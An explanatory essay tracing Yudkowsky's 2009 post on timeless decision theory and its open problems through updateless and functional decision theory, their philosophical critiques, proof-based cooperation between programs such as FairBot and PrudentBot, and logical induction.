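# Yudkowsky's 2009 Post "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve" and What Became of Its Problems

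## What the July 2009 post asked and the theory it took for granted

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. People disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act, so the agent picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had done. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two quantities as E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a, and E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to a.

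In July 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published a blog post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, about a third theory, which was his own. He described three problems that timeless decision theory (TDT) could not handle and invited readers to try them, but he did not explain the theory itself. The motivation for a third theory comes from cases that the other two handle badly.

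### Boxes, prisoners and a hitchhiker

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these cases, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A predictor sets two boxes before you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. You may take both boxes or only B. The predictor put $1,000,000 in B if it expected you to take only B, and left B empty if it expected you to take both. By the time you choose, it has set up the boxes and left. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the long write-up that followed the post, adds that you have watched a thousand such games and the predictor was right every time.

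An EDT agent takes only box B. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice people make. Taking one box is then worth R × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better if R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. A CDT agent takes both boxes. Let p be its probability that B is full. Nothing it does now can change p, so taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Against a good predictor, the CDT agent gets $1,000 and the EDT agent gets $1,000,000.

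EDT seems to do better there, but it gives a bad answer in another problem. Suppose a study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A gene causes the abscesses and also gives people a taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of abstainers die; among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of abstainers die. Chewing lowers the risk for both groups, yet an EDT agent who goes by the overall figures refuses the gum, because chewing would be evidence that it has the gene. A CDT agent chews. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already feels the craving learns nothing more from giving in to it, but they acknowledge that the same reply leads to taking both boxes. Yudkowsky wanted a theory whose agents take one box and chew the gum.

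In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns one more point whatever the other player does, so two CDT agents defect and get 1 each. An EDT agent facing a near-copy of itself cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

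Yudkowsky opened the July post with Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up. You are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, the psychologist known for reading facial expressions. He will take you to town if you will pay him $100 from a cash machine when you get there. Once in town, you would have no reason to pay. You know this, so your "yes" is a lie, and Ekman sees it and drives off. CDT and EDT agents both die here, because by the time the payment is due, the rescue is an established fact, and given that fact, paying only loses them $100.

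### Why an agent that can rewrite itself would drop CDT

Yudkowsky argues against CDT using CDT's own reasoning. Suppose a CDT agent, perhaps a program with access to its source code, expects to face Newcomb's problem next week. Today it can either leave its decision procedure alone or add an exception that makes it take only box B. The predictor has not yet examined the agent, so adding the exception would cause the predictor to fill the box. The agent therefore calculates that it will get $1,000,000 if it adds the exception and $1,000 if it doesn't, and it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky calls a decision theory reflectively consistent if agents running it would not rather run something else, so CDT is reflectively inconsistent.

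He counted such a wish against a theory only in problems where the payoff depends on what you decide and not on how you reached the decision. This rules out a case in which a superintelligence threatens to kill your daughter unless you pick between two boxes by alphabetical order, without weighing the consequences. Anyone who could rewrite themselves to comply would do so, but that would be no evidence that alphabetical order is a good way to decide. Newcomb's problem qualifies, since an agent who takes only box B out of superstition gets the million too. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had considered a version of the complaint in 1978 and were not persuaded. They answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich.

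A defender of CDT can grant that you should rewrite yourself today, if you can, and still hold that an agent who reaches the boxes without having done so should take both, since it is then too late to rewrite. The two sides disagree about whether the rationality of an act depends on the benefits of being the kind of agent who performs it, and the self-modification argument doesn't settle that. Yudkowsky also admitted that he knew of no formal framework for comparing whole decision algorithms and could only work through particular problems. The dispute continues. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, August 2026) defends taking both boxes against any predictor that people could actually build today, and argues that CDT itself favours one box if the predictor works by simulating your thoughts.

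Yudkowsky counted an answer as right if an agent able to rewrite itself would adopt it in advance, a standard that matters for everything that came after.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky sketched the theory on 19 August 2009, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He began with a puzzle about causal graphs, the diagrams of nodes and arrows that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes and effects. One rule for reading such a graph is, roughly, that if you know everything upstream of two events, and neither affects the other, then learning about one tells you nothing more about the other.

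Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to compute 123 × 456. You have inspected both machines down to the last transistor, but you have not done the multiplication. If someone tells you that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that the one on Venus does too, before light could travel from one planet to the other. The two displays are therefore not independent as far as you are concerned, although by the rule they should be. The rule holds for dice because full knowledge of the physical set-up leaves no shared uncertainty, but with the calculators you can know all the physics and still not know the answer to the multiplication, on which both displays depend.

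So Yudkowsky gave the answer its own node, with arrows running to both displays. The node behaves like any hidden common cause. If the machines are slightly unreliable, and two out of three show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086, you infer the probable result from the displays as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper has a version with bets, in which a reliable source tells you that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168. You might give each number a 50% chance of appearing on either calculator, but you would not give a 25% chance to the first calculator showing 669,186 and the second 669,168, or pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if they do. The node represents a kind of ignorance, and without it the graph gives bad predictions. Yudkowsky said explicitly that including it does not imply that numbers exist somewhere and push transistors around.

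From there it is a short step to decisions. An agent's choice is also the output of a computation, and the same computation may run in more than one place: in the agent, say, and in a predictor's simulation of the agent. A TDT agent includes a node for the output of its own decision procedure, imagines setting that node to each available act in turn, and follows the arrows to see what the world would then be like. The formula in *Ingredients*, lightly tidied, is

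argmax over A of Σ over O of U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

where A ranges over acts, O over outcomes, and the boxed arrow means "if this computation yielded A, then O would follow". A CDT agent makes a similar calculation but sets only its own physical act. An EDT agent sets nothing and simply conditions on the act.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one box" makes the simulation choose one box, so the predictor fills B and the agent collects $1,000,000. Setting it to "both" leaves the agent with $1,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent running the same procedure, the agent cooperates because cooperating gives both players 5 and defecting gives both 1. In the gum problem, the agent chews because its computation has no effect on the gene. The hitchhiker pays the driver even once it is safe in town, because it concludes that the driver would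 have left it in the desert if its computation had yielded a refusal.

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, objected in the comments that all this might amount to assuming the favoured answer. People disagree over Newcomb's problem because they disagree about whether you should imagine the simulation's choice changing along with yours, and using a single node for both choices stipulates that it does. Yudkowsky later replied that the alternative is worse, because a CDT agent who imagines choosing differently from a faithful simulation of itself is imagining one computation with two answers, as if 678 × 987 came to one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune. That is a good reply for exact copies, but it is much weaker for agents who merely resemble each other, which was the case that worried Drescher more.

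### Three problems in July and two more in August

None of this was in print when Yudkowsky wrote the July post. A participant in the Singularity Institute's summer project had asked whether any problem in "Friendly AI", the attempt to design AI that reliably serves human interests, could be separated from the rest, handed to someone else and perhaps written up. Yudkowsky wrote that the answer was almost always no, and that this was the one exception he could think of. Anyone who took it on could assume that a working theory for the simpler cases already existed. He said that explaining the theory would take a long series of posts, and that he would write more urgent things first unless somebody offered to let him do a PhD thesis on it.

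Several readers found this exasperating. One compared it to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before he had published general relativity. Another told Yudkowsky to post the theory already. They had a point. Wei Dai, a regular participant, posted a theory of his own on 13 August, then asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about uncertainty over the outputs of computations. Mentioning this would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky answered in *Ingredients*, which opens with Wei Dai's question.

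In the July post, Yudkowsky identified exactly where TDT stopped working. The theory needs everyone else's behaviour to depend only on the agent's own choice. Some problems stipulate this: the predictor fills the box if you will take only that box, and the driver stops if you will pay. In others it follows from symmetry, as when two agents in the same position run the same procedure and each can treat the other's move as a copy of its own. Where neither holds, setting the node for the agent's choice to a given act may not determine an outcome, because the others may be responding to how the agent's choice depends on theirs.

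He then had three problems without a general solution:

1. In what others call counterfactual mugging, Omega (his name for the honest, reliable predictor) tosses a fair coin, sees it land heads and asks you for $1,000, explaining that on tails it would have given you $1,000,000 if and only if it predicted that you would pay on heads.
2. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and for every division that a majority can agree on there is a different majority whose members would all get more from another division.
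3. Many agents in unlike positions each want their choice to depend on how the others' choices depend on their own, and the chain of conditions never ends.

Only the endless chain directly restates the limit. In the coin problem, Omega's behaviour does depend on a single choice of yours, but you already know that the coin has cost you the million, and TDT had no formal way of deciding as if you did not know. By August Yudkowsky thought that Dai and Vladimir Nesov might have dealt with this problem through what became updateless decision theory. The pie problem has no predictor, and is hard because no coalition is stable.

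In August, in the comments under *Ingredients*, Yudkowsky conceded two problems that are not in the July post: logical uncertainty and the question of who acts first. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what you know, such as the output of a known program that you have not yet run. All of TDT depends on it, and a commenter pointed out that nobody knew how to assign a probability even to a simple mathematical statement like P = NP. Yudkowsky agreed that he had no good formal theory. He wrote that he had drawn "a boundary rope around a few simple logical inferences" and attached them to causal graphs.

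Yudkowsky made the other concession after Dai described a game in which you would do better sending a CDT program to play for you than a TDT one. Yudkowsky wondered whether the TDT players on the other side might resolve to defect against anyone who tried that. But you could equally resolve to ignore their resolution, and he had no account of which resolution comes first. He listed this as another open problem, and further down the thread he called his theory's incompleteness about this kind of ordering "the real key issue".

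## Counterfactual mugging: paying after the coin has landed against you

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you for $1,000 after a fair coin lands heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have given you $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on heads. You will never meet Omega again, and paying gets you nothing.

According to the wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov posted the problem on the forum LessWrong on 19 March 2009, with stakes of $100 and $10,000. Yudkowsky raised the stakes in his July post. He first credited the problem to Drescher's *Good and Real*, then added a correction saying that Nesov had come up with it independently and that Drescher's book has a related puzzle. In that puzzle, box B is transparent and holds the million only if Omega predicts that you will take only box B whether it looks full or empty.

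Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r whichever policy you have, paying is still better as long as r exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. After the toss, you know that the coin landed heads, so you have no chance of getting the million, and you can either lose $1,000 or lose nothing.

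Paying Omega is harder to accept than taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where you can at least point to the one-boxers who got rich. Everyone who pays on heads ends up $1,000 poorer, and only those who saw tails profit from being the kind of person who pays. The wiki entry calls this a "mixed-upside" case, because the benefits go to other possible versions of you.

The problem can also look like a trick. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the foundations of decision theory, prefers a card game that has the same structure but no suspicious offer. You draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it. An opponent who knows how you think then states a probability p that the card is high, and you lose p² dollars. If you draw a low card, showing it costs you nothing. But if you always show low cards, the opponent will conclude that any hidden card is high, and you will lose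 a dollar whenever you draw a high one. That averages 50 cents a game, while never showing your card costs 25 cents a game. So when you draw a low card, you should hide it and lose 25 cents, for the sake of the self who might have drawn a high card and wanted to keep it secret.

### Why a TDT agent keeps its money

A TDT agent works out what would follow from each possible output of its computation, given what it now knows, including how the coin landed. If its computation returns "pay", then Omega's prediction is "will pay", but on heads Omega only asks for money, and the prediction earns the agent nothing. The agent would lose $1,000 by paying, so it refuses.

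The day before, the same agent would have rewritten itself to pay, so TDT fails the test that Yudkowsky had used against CDT. He said so in the July post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, where he called paying the only reflectively consistent answer.

CDT and EDT agents refuse too, although both would agree to pay if asked early enough. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that a CDT agent will commit only before Omega has scanned it, because after that its commitment can't affect the simulation. An EDT agent will commit at any time until it sees the coin, provided that it treats its choice as evidence about the simulation's choice. Either agent has an ordinary reason to pay if it thinks it might itself be the simulation that Omega runs on the tails branch, since its answer may cause the payout. But Omega might predict the agent without simulating it in any detail, and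 then this reason disappears.

### The world as a program that calls you

Wei Dai's solution, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), was to stop updating. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input string X containing all its memories and sense data and must return an output string Y. Dai then asks what follows from S returning Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

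The first consequence is that any program that calls S with input X will receive Y. The choice also affects programs that never call S but call some other routine that always gives the same answer, or that gives only the first bit of the answer. Dai then treats the physical universe as one of these programs, with the agent as a subroutine somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program the universe is, so it has a list of candidates P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways that all of them might run. For each possible output Y, a component that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition subroutine" estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility:

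Y* = argmax over Y of Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …)

where each E is a complete execution history of one program, and P_Y is the probability that the intuition assigns to those histories given output Y.

In this procedure, the agent never rules out worlds that its observations contradict. The input X only identifies which calls to S the agent is answering. If a program never calls S with X and nothing else in it depends on the answer, the agent can ignore that program. But a program that does depend on the answer counts at full weight, even if the agent's observations show that the agent is not in it.

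Dai's first example was Nesov's problem, written as a short program. The agent starts with $100. If the coin is heads, the program calls S("heads") and takes away $100 if the answer is "give $100". If the coin is tails, the program runs Omega's prediction of S("heads") and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that gives the money ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. When the agent receives the input "heads", it compares these two averages, just as it would have before the toss, so it pays.

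An agent like this can still learn from evidence, as Dai's second example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one by one, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the ball will be red. It gets a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The strategy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the balls that are left, which is one half at first, four ninths after one red ball, and three eighths after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same numbers. The UDT agent gets them by choosing the best rule for turning histories into predictions, and under that rule its predictions depend on the balls already drawn.

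Dai acknowledged that the mathematical intuition was a placeholder, because nobody knew how to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Counterfactual mugging doesn't seem to have been his main concern. His 2012 *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* includes Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma and several puzzles about copies and observers, but not the mugging. Yudkowsky still gave him credit for it. In December 2009, while arguing with Dai about whether TDT needed a proper write-up, he remarked that Dai had solved one of the problems in the July post.

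### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai found a bug. Suppose Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and that you are copy 1. Each copy must choose option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

A UDT agent that receives the input "1" considers what would follow from answering A. If answering A means that the other copy also answers A, then by symmetry answering B means that the other copy also answers B, and the agent expects nothing either way. If answering A means that the other copy answers B, then by symmetry answering B means that the other copy answers A, and the agent expects $10 either way. The agent is indifferent in both cases, so it might as well answer A. The other copy reasons the same way about the input "2" and also answers A, so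 they get nothing.

The agent goes wrong because it optimises its answer to one input at a time. In Dai's repaired version, UDT 1.1, the agent first compares whole policies without using its input. Here there are four: both copies say A, both say B, copy 1 says A and copy 2 says B, or the reverse. The last two tie for best. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. Each copy then looks up its own number and follows the chosen policy. Copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B, and both get paid.

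A single agent can have the same problem. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the opposite result chooses differently. An agent running the original UDT may take the $10 if it starts out expecting the simulation to do so. An agent that chooses a policy covering both results takes the $20 whichever result it sees.

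The repair works because the copies share their code and preferences. Dai doubted that anything similar would work for agents that differ in both. He had just shown that an agent that reasons about how its choices are logically related could fail to coordinate even with itself, and he wondered whether fairness between different agents would have to be specified directly.

### Functional decision theory and the case against it

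*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) combines parts of TDT and Dai's theory. It keeps TDT's causal graph, with a node for the output of the agent's decision function, but its treatment of observations is closer to Dai's. A CDT agent conditions on what it sees, whereas an FDT agent switches to the node for what its function returns given that observation. An FDT agent that sees heads therefore sets the node for "my output on seeing heads" and leaves the probability of heads at 50%. That node affects the agent's own act if the coin is heads and Omega's prediction if it is tails, so the agent calculates the same $499,500 expected value for paying as before, and pays.

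FDT as printed doesn't include Dai's repair, though. The formula in the paper is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

where P is the agent's probabilities, G the graph, x the observation, a an act and V the payoff. It searches over acts for one observation at a time, as the original UDT did. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they prefer a version that searches over policies, that this makes a difference in certain problems with several agents, and that it makes none in their paper. That is a lot to leave to a footnote, since an agent using the printed formula can still fail the problem of the two numbered copies. Dai, for his part, did not endorse their reliance on causal graphs. According to Soares, he was holding out for a theory that conditions on facts about the agent's output, as an EDT agent conditions on its act.

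Most of the argument over FDT has been about blackmail. In one of the paper's cases, a blackmailer demands $1,000 not to release information that would cost you $1,000,000. She threatens only people who she predicts will pay. If you would pay, you lose $1,000, but if you would refuse and she wrongly threatens refusers 0.09% of the time, you lose $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat and knowing that she has made a mistake and that refusing will cost it the million. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, above which the agent pays.

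The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his examples, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz writes that of course you should pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but Schwarz replies that you are already facing it, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

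In the best known reply, LessWrong user dxu argued that Schwarz was assuming without argument that the "you" in the story is the real you. The blackmailer has to predict what you would do if she threatened you, and the story could equally describe the hypothetical you in her prediction. If you refuse, you are very probably that hypothetical you, and your refusal keeps her from threatening the real you. Schwarz answered in 2020 that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but he found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

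Schwarz has the stronger case in this exchange. If the prediction involves a conscious simulation that cares about the original, a CDT agent also has a reason to refuse, as another commenter pointed out to dxu. If it doesn't, dxu's reply requires you to doubt whether you exist. FDT doesn't need this reply, because Yudkowsky and Soares have a simpler argument. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance to refuse, it is rational to act as though you had. Schwarz denies that the second claim follows from the first, and he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

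Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Of two agents already facing the blackmailer, the one who pays does better. FDT agents come out ahead only if you also count how rarely they face her. Schwarz thinks it's reasonable to count that, but says it doesn't always favour FDT. In his example, you know that having children would make you miserable, though you would still rather be miserable than not exist. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents declined to have children, you would probably never have been born, so an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent is childless and content. Schwarz adds that you can make a CDT agent resist blackmail by giving it some pride, so that it would rather take the blackmailer down with it than submit. The equivalent for the mugging would be an agent that cares how things go for it in worlds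 it knows aren't real, and it is hard to say how that differs from being updateless.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill states the rule that Schwarz's intuition suggests, and calls it Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring, you should choose the act that brings the most. In his example, you must take one of two boxes. An almost infallible predictor expected you to take the right-hand box, so she put a live bomb in the left-hand one. You can see the bomb, and taking the right-hand box costs $100. Because agents who would take the left-hand box even then almost always find it empty, an FDT agent takes it and burns.

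Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs must also refuse Omega, because once the coin has landed you know everything that matters to the choice. Blackmail is an easier case for FDT because few of the agents who would refuse ever receive a threat. In the mugging, half of the agents who would pay lose their money, even when Omega predicts perfectly. UDT solves the problem if you think an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do in advance. Otherwise there was no problem to solve, because the CDT agent was right to keep its $1,000.

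### Which earlier self should choose?

Even someone who accepts the standard has to say which earlier point of view counts. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another early LessWrong post, asks where the two 0.5s in the sum come from. It takes for granted that you would pay, so the question isn't meant to cast doubt on paying. The answer seems obvious for a coin that everyone agrees is fair, but you were once unsure of other things too.

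One of Nesov's readers imagined a being called No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega's request for $100, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing has one of $10,000 × p, so you should adopt the policy of paying only if p is below about 0.33. When Omega turns up, an ordinary agent concludes that No-mega isn't coming. A UDT agent still uses the original probabilities, so whether it pays Omega depends on p, even though it knows that it hasn't met No-mega.

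The problem gets harder if Omega replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega picks a far-off digit without looking. It asks you for $1,000 if the digit is even, and pays you $1,000,000 if the digit is odd and you would have paid had it been even. Before you calculate the digit, this is as good a bet as the coin. Once you calculate it and find that it is even, the world in which you get the million is mathematically impossible, whereas with the coin it merely didn't happen. In Dai's 2009 design, the mathematical intuition supplies the probabilities. If it is good enough, it will compute the digit and give the odd case a probability of zero. The agent then has no reason to pay, like an agent that updates on seeing the coin.

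To pay, the agent has to choose as it would have chosen before it knew the digit. With a coin, it can go back to the probabilities it held before looking, but with mathematics there is no natural earlier state of knowledge to go back to. A minute ago, the agent didn't know the digit but did know arithmetic. Much earlier, it didn't know that 7 × 8 is 56. Omega could have used that fact instead of the digit, yet hardly anyone would give up $1,000 to benefit a world where 7 × 8 is something else. Earlier still, the agent knew too little to work out what any policy would lead to. UDT has no rule for choosing among these states.

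In the urn example, an agent could respond to evidence without updating, but only because its prior already included every order in which the balls could come out. A real agent will sometimes discover a possibility it had never considered, and a policy chosen before then may be bad. In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed "open-minded" updatelessness as a remedy. When their agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include it and works out which policy would have been best under the revised prior. It still doesn't condition on ordinary observations, so it still pays Omega. The proposal depends on a clear distinction between thinking of something new and learning that something is true, and working out the digit of pi doesn't fit neatly into either category.

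By September 2023 Dai himself had become less confident, writing that he was really not sure whether UDT was even on the right track. One of his reasons was that nobody had been able to get the obvious extension to mathematical ignorance to work. Another was that people seem to care about themselves in particular, while a UDT agent's preferences are about how whole worlds turn out and don't single out a "me". He thought UDT's main achievement might have been to show that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

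## Agents that predict each other, and uncertainty about what a computation will return

Choosing a policy in advance settles what to do when Omega's behaviour depends only on yours, but it helps less when the other party is also choosing in response to you. Suppose you and another player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can predict each other. You would do better to defect against someone who cooperates whatever you do, so you want to cooperate only with someone who will cooperate if and only if you do. The other player reasons in the same way, so whether they meet your condition depends on whether you meet theirs, which depends on whether they meet yours, and so on.

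In the July post, *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky stopped this regress by appealing to symmetry, since two players who run the same procedure on the same problem will make the same move. One reader objected that anyone allowed to argue from symmetry could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma without TDT. The reply was that two computations with the same structure must return the same answer, even if nobody has worked through the regress inside them, but that an agent still needs a decision theory that lets it use this fact when it chooses, which TDT does and CDT doesn't.

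Symmetry only helps players who have matching options and think alike. When a buyer haggles with a seller, their moves don't correspond, and Yudkowsky had no way to stop the regress in cases like that.

### Cooperation by proof

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that avoids this by cooperating only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own. Moshe Tennenholtz later used the same idea to illustrate what he called program equilibrium, in which two programs can read each other's code and neither player would gain by submitting a different program. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy's code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

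*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-authored, replaced matching with proof. Its program FairBot reads its opponent's code, cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot's proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms are enough because statements about programs can be encoded as statements about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

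When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with the way they work. Vladimir Slepnev first showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose you can prove that a certain statement is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, you can then prove the statement itself. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "if this is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is odd, because you might expect a system of axioms to prove it for every statement.

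Suppose two people each write a FairBot, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. Because of how the programs work, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
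4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate. They don't have to check whether they are similar, and they can use different axioms, provided that both sets are strong enough for the argument to work. But if both programs cooperated by default and defected only if they proved that the other would defect, the same four steps would make them both defect.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. Yudkowsky had written in July that he would defect against such an opponent. Barasz and colleagues defend defecting with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, and nobody thinks you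 should cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes both tests, and so does another PrudentBot, by a version of the four-step argument. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, because it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the DefectBot test with an extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

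PrudentBot needs a test that involves a third program. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program decides only by what it can prove about the opponent's behaviour towards itself, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Both opponents provably cooperate with such a program, so it can't distinguish between them. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if he defected. PrudentBot instead tests how the opponent treats DefectBot, which can give a different answer. For example, a program that defects against DefectBot's exact code and cooperates with every other program passes both of PrudentBot's tests. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with it, although the program would have cooperated even if PrudentBot had defected.

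The 2014 result has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. Each player must be able to read the other's true source code, and the proofs may take far too long to find. A FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with its twin if the limit is high enough, and the 2016 paper develops a version of Löb's theorem for agents with bounded computing power. No program of this kind is best, because whenever two of them behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. In games with several good outcomes, programs like these only replace the original game with a bargaining problem over which outcome to aim for.

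*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the argument. In an appendix, it derives the FairBot equilibrium from Löb's theorem and then checks that neither player would gain by leaving it. If one player switched to a program that defected, there would be no proof that it cooperated, so FairBot would defect too. This solves the regress for two programs that can read each other and have an obvious outcome to agree on, but Yudkowsky had asked about many agents in different positions.

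### Putting prices on unproved statements

Often an agent can't find a proof because the other agent is too complicated or time is too short. It then needs probabilities for what computations will return, which was the gap Yudkowsky had conceded in August. Dai had made the complaint about P = NP in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He also asked how to calculate the correlation between two agents that were neither identical nor provably equivalent. Yudkowsky replied that people reason about such things all the time, seemingly with good results.

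Dai also illustrated why this matters with two similar agents who play a Prisoner's Dilemma in turn, where the second player sees the first player's move. A UDT agent moving second doesn't update on what it sees, so its choice can still be correlated with the first player's. But if it has enough computing power to work out the first player's move for itself, it is no longer uncertain about that move, the correlation disappears, and it defects. The first player expects this and defects too. Whether this happens depends on how the second player's "mathematical intuition" works, which Dai had left open.

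Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about what a computation will return, because it assumes you already know every logical truth. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the theory requires you to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if you have never calculated it.

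*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market instead. Every day, a reasoner posts a price for each sentence in a formal language and has to buy and sell at those prices. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover publishes its results. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are programs that take the prices as input and output trades. They can run for longer each day, but their running time must be at most polynomial in n, the usual standard of efficiency in computer science. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market.

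The price of "1 + 1 = 2" can't stay at 50 cents forever. If it did, a trader could buy one share a day, and once the theorem-prover had published the sentence, every further share would bring a certain profit of 50 cents. The trader's profits would then grow without limit.

The rules also have to cover sentences that nobody can ever prove or refute. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with what the theorem-prover has published so far. Suppose it has published a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either one. A trader who had bought ten shares of the first at 20 cents each and ten of the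 second at 30 cents each would have paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10.

Their main theorem is that a computable procedure can produce prices that satisfy the criterion. Traders must respond to price changes without sudden jumps, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The procedure merges more and more traders into one large trader over time, and sets prices so that this trader can't make unlimited profit. Without the ban on jumps, a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" could have no stable price, because traders could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at or above 50 cents.

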